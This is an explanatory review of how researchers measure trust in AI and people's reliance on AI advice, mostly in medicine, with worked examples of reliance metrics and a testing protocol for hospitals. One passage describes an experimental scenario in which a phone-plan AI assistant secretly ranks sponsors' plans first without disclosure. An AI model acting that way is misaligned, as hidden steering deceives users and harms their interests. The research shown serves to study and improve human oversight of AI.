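Evaluators can compare a system's measured reliability with how far people trust it. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with medical AI, 57 of which measured trust. Of those, 41 used self-reports such as questionnaires and 17 observed behaviour. Only six checked whether trust matched the AI's performance, so researchers know much less about whether clinicians' trust is justified than about how much they trust AI.

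### How trust questionnaires work

The most widely used questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust, for example that the system is dependable or that the person feels confident in it. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that its actions will cause harm. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12.

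The scale's developers grouped words that people associate with trust, then wrote statements based on those groups. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), an online catalogue of questionnaires, point out that the developers tested the words but did not report how they turned them into statements.

A single score also treats distrust as the opposite of trust. Suppose a doctor finds a system accurate but suspects that its maker is steering her towards its own products. If her ratings average 5 on the trust statements and 5.4 on the distrust statements, her overall score is 4.0, the same as that of a colleague who has no opinion and answers 4 to everything.

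Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether trust and distrust are a single attitude. Each of 1,485 US residents watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, one behaving well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said that the sky was brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate attitudes lie behind a set of answers. A model with one attitude fitted the answers poorly. A model that separated trust from distrust fitted better and met two of the three cut-offs the researchers relied on. They recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

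Trust and distrust may look like two separate attitudes only because people answer negatively worded statements differently. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* and could not rule out this explanation. But Scharowski and colleagues also found that pleasant feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations would be about the same size. Reporting both scores requires no extra questions, since people answer all 12 items anyway.

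*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the survey skews answers towards the positive end, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. An average of 5 out of 7 may therefore overstate trust, although a comparison between two systems can still be fair if the skew affects both equally. The survey's last item, on familiarity with the system, correlates only weakly with the rest in McGrath and colleagues' data, which makes sense because people can be very familiar with something they don't trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that many questionnaires mix trust as an attitude with the intention to use a system.

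Trust can also change within minutes, so someone who fills in a questionnaire at the end of a shift may mostly be reporting how the last case went. McGrath and colleagues shortened the scale to three statements that people can respond to after every case: they are confident in the AI, it is reliable, and they can trust it. The researchers tested both versions with short stories about an AI assistant that had earlier helped the reader choose a phone plan. On the short scale, average trust was 2.66 when the plan had turned out badly and 5.22 when it had turned out well. On the full scale, the averages were 3.45 and 5.05, so the short version showed a larger difference between the two groups.

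Some questionnaires measure a person's general tendency to trust technology. The version of the Human-Computer Trust Scale in *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) has nine items, each rated from 1 to 5. Such measures help separate a person's general leaning from their opinion of one system. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, people more inclined to trust machines gave higher trust scores to systems that performed well, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.67. For systems that performed badly, the correlations were close to zero. A general tendency to trust other people was unrelated to trust in any of the systems.

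### Comparing perceived accuracy with measured accuracy

A trust score of 5.2 out of 7 cannot be compared directly with a system's accuracy, so it cannot show whether people trust the system too much. It is more useful to ask them how many of the next 100 cases they expect the system to get right, then subtract its measured accuracy as a percentage. A positive result means they trust it too much, and a negative result means they trust it too little. Both figures must refer to the same task and the same kind of patient.

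Suppose a radiologist estimates how accurate a system will be on 1,000 scans of three types.

| Case type | Scans | Estimated accuracy | Measured accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 90% | 98% | −8 |
| Moderate | 200 | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Hard | 200 | 84% | 60% | +24 |
| All | 1,000 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 0 |

Her trust looks perfectly calibrated overall, because she expects 122 errors and the system makes 122, but she expects too many in the easy scans (60, when there are 12) and too few in the hard scans (32, when there are 80). If she divides her checking time according to where she expects errors, she will spend about half of it on easy scans, which contain a tenth of the errors. Averaging the gaps without their signs reveals the problem, giving 9.6 points instead of zero.

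Evaluators should define the case types before they look at the system's errors. If they sorted the scans by whether the system was right, an estimate of 90% would always look too low for the scans it got right and far too high for those it got wrong.

Errors can cancel out in the same way in real data. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people tried to tell AI-generated videos from human-made ones and estimated their own accuracy, rather than a machine's. They were right 62% of the time, and their average estimate was within one percentage point of that. Individual estimates ranged from 67 points too low to 56 points too high. Strong performers tended to underestimate their accuracy, and weak performers tended to overestimate it. Part of this pattern is probably chance, since some people who score near the top of any short test are lucky.

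In the first experiment of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Their estimates were generally too high on the multiple-choice questions. However, the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so that the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and anyone who assumed a typical set of questions would have overestimated. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are also long outdated. For both reasons, the size of the overestimate is weak evidence of how people judge current systems.

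A second result depends less on how hard the questions were. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants' estimates reached about 60%, so their trust had poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms. The models' internal probabilities reached 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the models' explanations did not convey.

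### What changes professionals' trust

Early experience with a system affects trust more than it should. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 59 nurses and nine doctors judge AI advice on 21 invented patients. For each patient, the participants rated their trust in the advice, its transparency and how likely they were to act on it, and then learned whether it was right. The first four pieces of advice were right, and in one of the two sets of cases the average rating rose from 5.04 to 5.38 out of 7. But four right answers are weak evidence of reliability. The system was wrong in 11 of the 21 cases, or 52%, and a system with that error rate will start with four right answers about once in 20 tries.

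The average rating fell to 3.56 on the fifth case, where the advice was wrong for the first time. Participants gave that rating before being told about the error, so they had probably noticed that the advice was implausible. Over all 21 cases, they rated wrong advice 0.77 points lower than right advice. Clinicians' trust can therefore track reliability to some extent when they know enough to judge the advice itself, although some of the difference may come from the particular cases. Participants also trusted the AI less on patients they found hard to diagnose, which is sensible only if the AI is also less accurate on those patients.

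A visible error is real evidence of unreliability, but people often give a single error too much weight. A system that is 99.5% accurate will make about one mistake in 200 cases, so a doctor who sees that mistake has learned nothing new about the system. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which trust collapsed after an error even though the system was performing as expected. Choudhury and colleagues cite experiments in which trust was hard to rebuild after people had used a poor system, and sometimes fell while reliability was improving. Staff may therefore still distrust the software after a hospital replaces a bad version with a good one.

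In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the model's explanations and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, which helps if the model is less likely to be right. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately how likely the model was to be right. But their own answers were no more accurate, perhaps because few knew enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

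Explanations also have mixed effects among clinicians. Strong and colleagues' review includes 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported that these made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. Twenty-two found that some formats took more mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much, and some studies found both benefits and drawbacks. An explanation helps calibrate a doctor's trust if it gives the doctor something to check, such as the part of an X-ray where the system detected a fracture. If it only makes the answer sound well reasoned, trust will rise whether or not the answer is right.

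Colleagues and institutions also influence how far doctors trust AI. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, by Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, reviewed 40 studies of trust in medical AI. In a Swedish study of a tool for detecting melanoma, primary care doctors gave weight to certification and to recommendations from dermatologists. Both are good evidence if they rest on tests of the same version in similar patients, but weaker evidence otherwise, as the German results for the FDA-authorised IDx-DR showed.

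Ear, nose and throat doctors in another of these studies said a trustworthy AI would agree with their own clinical judgement and with expert analysis. But a doctor who trusts an AI only when it agrees with her will reject it when it could correct her mistakes.

Legal liability and professional autonomy affect people's willingness to use AI, but they are not evidence of how accurate it is. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital about using generative AI to write clinical documents. Staff who used it at least weekly were less likely than the others to fear liability, but about as likely to worry about factual errors (73% and 77%). Choudhury and colleagues suggest that some clinicians trust AI in general but don't want to use it because of accountability or other professional concerns. A doctor who thinks a tool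 threatens her authority might also give it a low score, however accurate it is.

### Accepting AI and letting it decide alone

Many professionals already use AI for tasks where they keep the final say. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,005 general practitioners in the United Kingdom, in which one in four used generative chatbots at work and 95% of those users had received no professional training in them. In early 2026, 44% of respondents in the Romanian hospital used generative AI for documents at least once a week. They mostly used it to write letters and discharge summaries, which they could correct before anyone acted on them.

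The Romanian questionnaire measured trust with five statements, including "The clinical text produced by GenAI tools is factually accurate". Respondents who had never used such a tool could still answer, so their scores reflect expectations rather than experience. The statement also sets no standard for accuracy, so if nine letters in ten were free of errors, one doctor might agree with it and another might disagree.

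Mertz and colleagues' review includes a German study of men with localised prostate cancer, who trusted AI more when a physician controlled it. Among Swedish women interviewed about AI in breast screening, trust in the AI depended on trust in the healthcare system. A patient survey may therefore partly measure what patients think of their hospital, and the same software could score differently in two countries.

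Asking whether people are "comfortable with AI in healthcare" is too vague to guide decisions about autonomy. A patient might be happy for a radiologist to consult an AI, hesitate if the radiologist looked only at scans the AI had flagged, and refuse if no radiologist was involved. Legal clients might welcome AI that finds earlier cases but not want it to decide whether to accept a settlement. A survey should ask about each arrangement separately, and state how accurate the system is and what the alternative would be. Refusing an AI diagnosis is a different choice for a patient who can see a specialist tomorrow than for one who faces a six-month wait.

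A related question is whether to tell patients that AI was involved. The cleanest experiment gives everyone the same advice and tells a randomly chosen half that it came from an AI. Any difference in trust must then come from the label. Logg and colleagues' experiments on algorithm appreciation showed that the label does not always lower trust. But those experiments did not concern a patient's own diagnosis, and the German prostate patients' preference for a physician in control suggests that the label might lower trust in that case.

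Disclosing that AI was used can lower people's trust to a more accurate level. Suppose patients expect 95% of ordinary test-result letters to be correct but only 88% of those labelled as AI-written, and 89% of the AI's letters are found to be correct. The label has lowered trust by seven points, to within one point of the letters' measured accuracy. An experiment that recorded only the drop in trust would make disclosure look harmful.

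Keeping quiet also carries a risk if people find out later. In another of McGrath and colleagues' experiments, some participants read that the phone-plan assistant had put paying companies' plans first without telling them. Their trust averaged 2.83 out of 7, against 5.09 among participants who read that sponsorship had not affected the ranking. The hidden sponsorship had also left the first group with a more expensive plan, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the concealment.

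### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

Trust scores are very good predictors of what people say they will do. In McGrath and colleagues' four studies, statistical models that included trust scores explained 70% to 88% of the variation in people's intentions to follow the AI. Much of this may be because the questions about trust and intentions are similar. People who have just said they can trust a system will seldom say they would ignore it.

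The link with actual behaviour is much weaker. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.43 between trust scores and how often people agreed with an AI's advice, which means trust scores explained about 18% of the variation in agreement. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants in every group switched from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision, and it was a weaker predictor than the person's prior opinion. A general propensity to trust may predict behaviour even less well, since *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which it did not predict reliance.

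People also misjudge how often they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. More than a fifth used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. A hospital that asks staff whether they would consult a chatbot about simple matters may therefore far underestimate how much they will use it.

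Clinicians accept AI advice more often when they trust it more. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted about 84% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. They trusted the wrong advice less, but often accepted it anyway. The rating scale has no point at which trust becomes too low to act on, and someone who rates their trust in a diagnosis 3 out of 7 may still accept it if they cannot think of a better one.

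Trust may have more effect on how carefully people check. Regular users in the Romanian hospital said they checked an average of 70% of AI-written documents line by line, and those with more trust checked fewer (a correlation of −0.31). Sixty-four per cent of the users had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. These figures are self-reported and come from a single hospital, and the users may have overstated how much they check. People who check less will also find fewer errors, which can keep their trust high.

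## Measuring whether people follow AI advice when they should

Stated trust predicts behaviour only loosely, so researchers also record what people do when a system advises them. Counting how often people follow the advice is easier than finding out whether it changed their decision and whether the change was for the better.

### The two-stage experiment

The standard method comes from older research on human advisers. A participant studies a case and records a decision, usually with a confidence rating. The participant then sees the AI's advice and decides again. Researchers score the advice and both decisions against a reference standard.

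In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person practised on two reviews with feedback, then judged 16 without it, earning 12 cents for every right decision. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that influenced it. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. A random selection would have given each person only about two pieces of wrong advice, too few to show how they handled it.

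The first decision shows what the person would have done alone. Without it, nobody can tell whether a doctor who agrees with the AI was persuaded or already thought the same.

Medical software often shows its recommendation alongside the case, so an experiment that displays the advice from the start is closer to practice, but it can't show what people would have decided without the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses two stages, in which people answer before seeing the advice, partly because people who see a chatbot's answer next to the question have less incentive to think for themselves, which can inflate over-reliance. A hospital whose software shows advice from the start would want to know about this extra over-reliance. The two-stage design may also understate over-reliance, since people who have just committed to an answer can be reluctant to give it up.

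Fogliato and colleagues tested both designs on predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues re-analysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) and think this conclusion should be reconsidered, because the best scores the two groups could have reached were different.

If the advice has to be visible from the start, researchers can randomly assign some participants to judge the same cases without AI. They can then estimate the average effect of the advice by comparing the groups, but they can't tell which decisions it changed.

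### Eight outcomes and three ways to label them

The person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis found three views on how to label them.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
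| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
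| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Researchers who take the traditional view ignore the person's first decision. If a doctor and an AI independently make the same mistake, these researchers count it as over-reliance, although the doctor would have made the mistake anyway. Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed the appropriateness view, think there is an ethical difference between an error caused by the AI's advice and an error by a doctor who could not have solved the case alone. They count only the four outcomes in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also excludes cases without initial disagreement, on the grounds that they do not clearly show reliance.

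Researchers who take the dominance view measure how strongly the AI influences people's decisions, and whether that influence helps or harms. Their labels can be confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that someone replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one, which counts as a success under the other two views. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that these researchers use odds ratios instead of simple proportions.

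### The measures in a worked example

Suppose a clinician and an AI each judge the same 100 yes/no cases. Both are right in 60, only the clinician in 10, only the AI in 20, and neither in 10. The clinician alone would score 70% and the AI alone 80%, and they disagree in 30 cases.

Suppose two clinicians, Dr Reed and Dr Cole, both start with these first decisions. Dr Reed switches to the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own answer in 6 of the 10 where only she is right. Dr Cole always follows the AI. Neither changes an answer that the AI agrees with. The last column of the table shows how many of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used each measure.

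| Measure | How to calculate it | Dr Reed | Dr Cole | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all cases | 80% | 80% | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all cases | 88% | 100% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of first disagreement | 60% | 100% | 8 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final decisions in those cases ÷ cases of first disagreement | 67% | 67% | 5 |
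| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 70% | 100% | 13 |
| Under-reliance rate | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 7.5% | 0% | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 0.70 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 0.60 | 0 | 9 |

Both clinicians score 80%. Dr Reed rejects six of the AI's errors but also six pieces of correct advice, so her judgement doesn't improve her score overall. A clinician who could always tell whether her own answer or the AI's was right would score 90%. She would still get the other ten cases wrong, because neither she nor the AI had the right answer.

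Dr Reed's agreement fraction of 88% overstates her reliance on the AI, because in 70 of those 88 cases she had already reached the AI's answer by herself. Similarly, she accepted wrong advice in 14 of 20 cases, an over-reliance rate of 70%, but in ten of those 14 she had already made the same mistake. In the ten cases where she was initially right and the AI was wrong, she switched to the AI's answer in four, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis list a third version, which divides those four cases by all 30 disagreements and gives 13%. Since the same behaviour can produce all three rates, an over-reliance rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

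Weight of advice measures reliance on numerical estimates. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If Dr Reed puts a patient's risk of stroke at 10%, the AI says 30% and she settles on 15%, she has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. The weight can't be calculated when both start with the same estimate, and it does not show whether she was right to change hers. Only one of the 22 studies used it.

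In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) ran two-stage experiments with more than 300 medical professionals and used confidence ratings to try to include cases where the doctor and the AI agreed. When both are right, they count reliance as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence then rises. When both are wrong and the doctor keeps the answer, they count reliance as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence falls. This uses more of the data, but scores can be very low even when decisions are good. If Dr Reed's confidence never changed, she would score 20%, although 80% of her final decisions were right. A doctor who was completely confident from the start could not become more confident, so her right answers in cases of agreement would never count.

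### Separating discrimination from willingness to follow

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should be interpreted together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 0.296 and a relative self-reliance of 0.719, which means they followed 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. Schemmer and colleagues took the relative self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants followed right advice about as rarely.

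Adding relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance gives a quick check of whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows a fixed share f of opposing advice, regardless of its quality, has a relative AI reliance of f and a relative self-reliance of 1 − f, which total 1. A higher total shows some ability to distinguish the two kinds of advice. Dr Reed's total is 1.30 and Dr Cole's is 1.00. The hotel-review participants' total was 1.01 without highlighted words and 1.08 with them.

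Signal detection theory expresses the same idea more formally. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where the person and the AI disagree. The hit rate (H) is the share of right advice that people follow, which is the same as relative AI reliance. The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of wrong advice that they follow, or 1 minus relative self-reliance. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and two formulas then separate discrimination (d′) from response bias (c):

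d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it. Dr Reed follows 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, so her d′ is z(0.7) − z(0.4), or about 0.78, and her c is about −0.14. For the hotel-review participants without highlighting, d′ is about 0.04 and c about 0.56, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong and leaned towards rejecting it. The formulas give no finite values for Dr Cole because z(1) is infinite. Someone who followed 99% of opposing advice, whether it was right or wrong, would have a d′ of zero and a c of about −2.3.

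Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and doctors looking for lesions in colonoscopy videos. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which indicates some ability to tell good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which indicates that people were generally too reluctant to change their minds.

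The same averages can be used to estimate how many right answers people missed because of this reluctance. The AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Following the AI in every disagreement would have given 21 right answers per 100 cases. People actually got about 17.5, seven by switching to the AI's answer and 10.5 by keeping their own.

However, the right correction depends on the task. In one of the ten datasets, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was 87% accurate and people were 51% accurate, so they could have improved just by taking the AI's advice more often. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive. They were 88% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate, so taking its advice more or less often would have helped little. They needed to get better at recognising when the AI was right.

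Separating the two quantities also guards against mistaking greater compliance for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people estimate used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. By design, the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Yet people followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, and they became no better at spotting errors. Because the AI was usually right, greater compliance could raise average accuracy and look like better judgement.

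### Measuring losses with decision theory

Guo and colleagues start from the best result that someone could achieve by choosing between their own answer and the AI's. They compare four scores:

- The baseline is the better of the two working alone. In the worked example, this is the AI's 80%.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information in each case to choose between the two answers. If that information were enough to identify every AI error, it would be 90%.
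- The constrained benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The last score is what the real person achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dr Reed followed the AI in 18 of the 30 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also followed it 18 times would do so only in cases where it was right, of which there were 20, and would keep the clinician's answer in all ten cases where it was wrong, scoring 88%. Dr Reed therefore lost two points to reliance and eight to discrimination, so advising her to follow the AI more often would address only the smaller loss.

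By the same calculation, all ten of Dr Cole's lost points are reliance loss, assuming that a careful reader could find every AI error. If nothing in the cases pointed to the errors, the best policy would be to always follow the more accurate system. The benchmark would then fall to 80%, and Dr Cole would have lost no points. Someone who followed the AI in 18 disagreements chosen at random would score 76% on average.

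The hard part is therefore estimating how much information the cases provide. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat each case as if its details fully determined the answer, which probably overstates how well anyone could have done. They say their conclusions also held in a more cautious analysis that groups similar cases.

The method can change how an experiment is interpreted. In one study, people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with AI help. The researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants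 that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment could not have shown much benefit from human judgement.

Unlike simple accuracy, decision theory can also give errors different weights. Suppose the six AI errors Dr Reed blocked would have been missed cancers, while the six times she rejected correct advice each led to an unnecessary second scan. She and Dr Cole would still have the same accuracy, but most patients would prefer Dr Reed.

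### Whether it is wrong to follow a better system blindly

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that Dr Cole's relative self-reliance of 0 need not be a failure, because people should be judged on their strategy, given what they could know at the time. It gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on one of the rare occasions when it is wrong, a researcher who grades by outcome has to call this over-reliance. Grading by outcome also treats identical decisions differently. Two borrowers could submit identical loan applications and receive the same AI prediction, but if only one repays, following the advice counts as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other.

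Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should, as far as performance is concerned, always follow an AI that performs better than they do on average. In yes/no decisions, an AI that is more accurate than a person must be right in more than half of their disagreements, so a person who cannot tell when the AI is wrong does best by always following it. Overruling the AI case by case improves on this only if the person rejects more wrong advice than right advice, and Dr Reed rejects equal amounts of each.

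So a person who cannot tell good advice from bad can reasonably follow a system that is more accurate than they are on the kind of case in front of them, provided that its errors are no more harmful than their own. In another example from *In Search of Verifiability*, photographers rely on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong. Similarly, a clinician who knows that an AI does badly on scans from an old machine can rely on it for other scans and override it on those, even without being able to judge any single recommendation.

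Dr Cole's policy may be reasonable, but his approval doesn't protect anyone from the AI's mistakes, because his accuracy always equals the AI's. If an update lowered the AI's accuracy from 80% to 60%, his would also fall to 60%, below the 70% he could manage alone. A relative self-reliance near 0 is therefore a good reason not to count a clinician as a safeguard, though it is a poor reason to blame them.

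A person can score well on measures of reliance without being good at the job. *In Search of Verifiability* describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who always recognise when an AI is right and work on the problem themselves when it is wrong. The AI is right 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but Avery ends up right in 82% of cases and Blake in 55%. Researchers need to report final accuracy alongside any measure of reliance.

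### What researchers have measured so far

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from novices, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's April 2026 review. Researchers recruited most of them online, and the average study had about 309 participants. Almost half the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used simulated AI rather than a working system. Two-stage decisions, in which participants decide once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward, are now standard. Twenty studies used them, and four showed the advice from the start (some did both).

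Researchers disagree on how to score the results. Ten of the studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance, although in Berger and colleagues' data people more often failed to take good advice than accepted bad advice. The review also found little research on how reliance changes as people gain experience with a system, which a hospital would need to know after the first month.

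The usual measures also leave out checking. A doctor who accepts advice at once and one who accepts it after looking up the drug's interactions have the same agreement fraction. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded checking while 192 people answered hard medical questions with help from a language model. Participants could search the web or open links that the model supplied. When the screen showed how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning, people checked outside sources less but did not agree with the model more often.

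### A protocol for a hospital or law firm

A hospital or firm does not need a research department to run a two-stage test on its own staff.

1. Choose one yes/no decision and collect past cases with a reference standard that does not depend on the AI or on the staff taking part. A law firm could use clauses from closed contracts, with a panel of senior lawyers deciding the right answer.
2. Run the current version of the AI on these cases and select 80, half of which it got wrong. Its real errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. If the AI is right 95% of the time, finding 40 errors will take about 800 past cases.
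3. Recruit 20 of the people who will use the system. Give each of them 40 cases drawn at random from the 80, spread over two sessions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had participants do 50 tasks each, after a short quiz to check that they knew they could change their answer.
4. Record the first decision and confidence, show the advice, then record the final decision, the new confidence, the time taken and any sources the person opened.
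5. Report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together, with the number of cases behind each.
6. Have a second group see the advice from the start, if that is how the software will work. Compare how often the two groups accept right and wrong advice.

Because half the advice in the test is wrong, final accuracy in the test will not match accuracy in practice. A better estimate uses the real frequency of each kind of case, which a silent trial with a reference standard can supply:

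expected accuracy = share where both are right + (relative AI reliance × share where only the AI is right) + (relative self-reliance × share where only the person is right)

For Dr Reed this gives 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 80%. The formula assumes people keep answers the AI agrees with. The estimate may also be too favourable, because staff who meet many errors in a test may be more alert than they would be with a system that rarely fails.

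The sample size depends on the number of informative cases, those where only the person or only the AI was right at first. Estimating a proportion near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 independent cases. If staff and AI err in the same pattern as in the worked example, each person's 40 cases will include about ten that count towards relative self-reliance and five that count towards relative AI reliance. Twenty people would then supply about 200 cases for the first measure and 100 for the second.

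These cases are not fully independent, because some people are more willing to switch than others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of informative cases per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. If ρ is 0.1, the 200 cases are equivalent to about 105 independent ones and the 100 to about 71, which gives margins of roughly 10 and 12 points. If ρ is 0.3, the margins grow to about 13 and 15 points. Adding people narrows the margins more than giving the same people more cases.

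If the cases were selected at random instead, the test would have to be much larger. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, and staff who are right on half of the cases it gets wrong, only one case in 40 would count towards relative self-reliance. Getting 96 such cases would take about 3,800 decisions, compared with 800 in the test described here.

Comparing two versions of the software also requires a larger sample. Each group needs about 174 independent informative cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. If ρ is 0.1, that takes about 33 people per group for relative self-reliance and 49 for relative AI reliance. Few departments have that many specialists, so a hospital will probably have to run the test jointly with other hospitals.

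## How doctors over-rely and under-rely on AI, and what corrects it

In several experiments on reliance, practising doctors followed wrong AI advice on cases they could probably have judged correctly alone. In others, they ignored a system that was clearly more accurate than they were. Both errors can occur in the same department, and correcting one can make the other worse.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

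In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience.

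| Readers | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers gave the wrong grade more than half the time. The table compares readers' performance after wrong suggestions with their performance after right ones, not with their unaided performance, so part of each gap may be due to right suggestions helping them.

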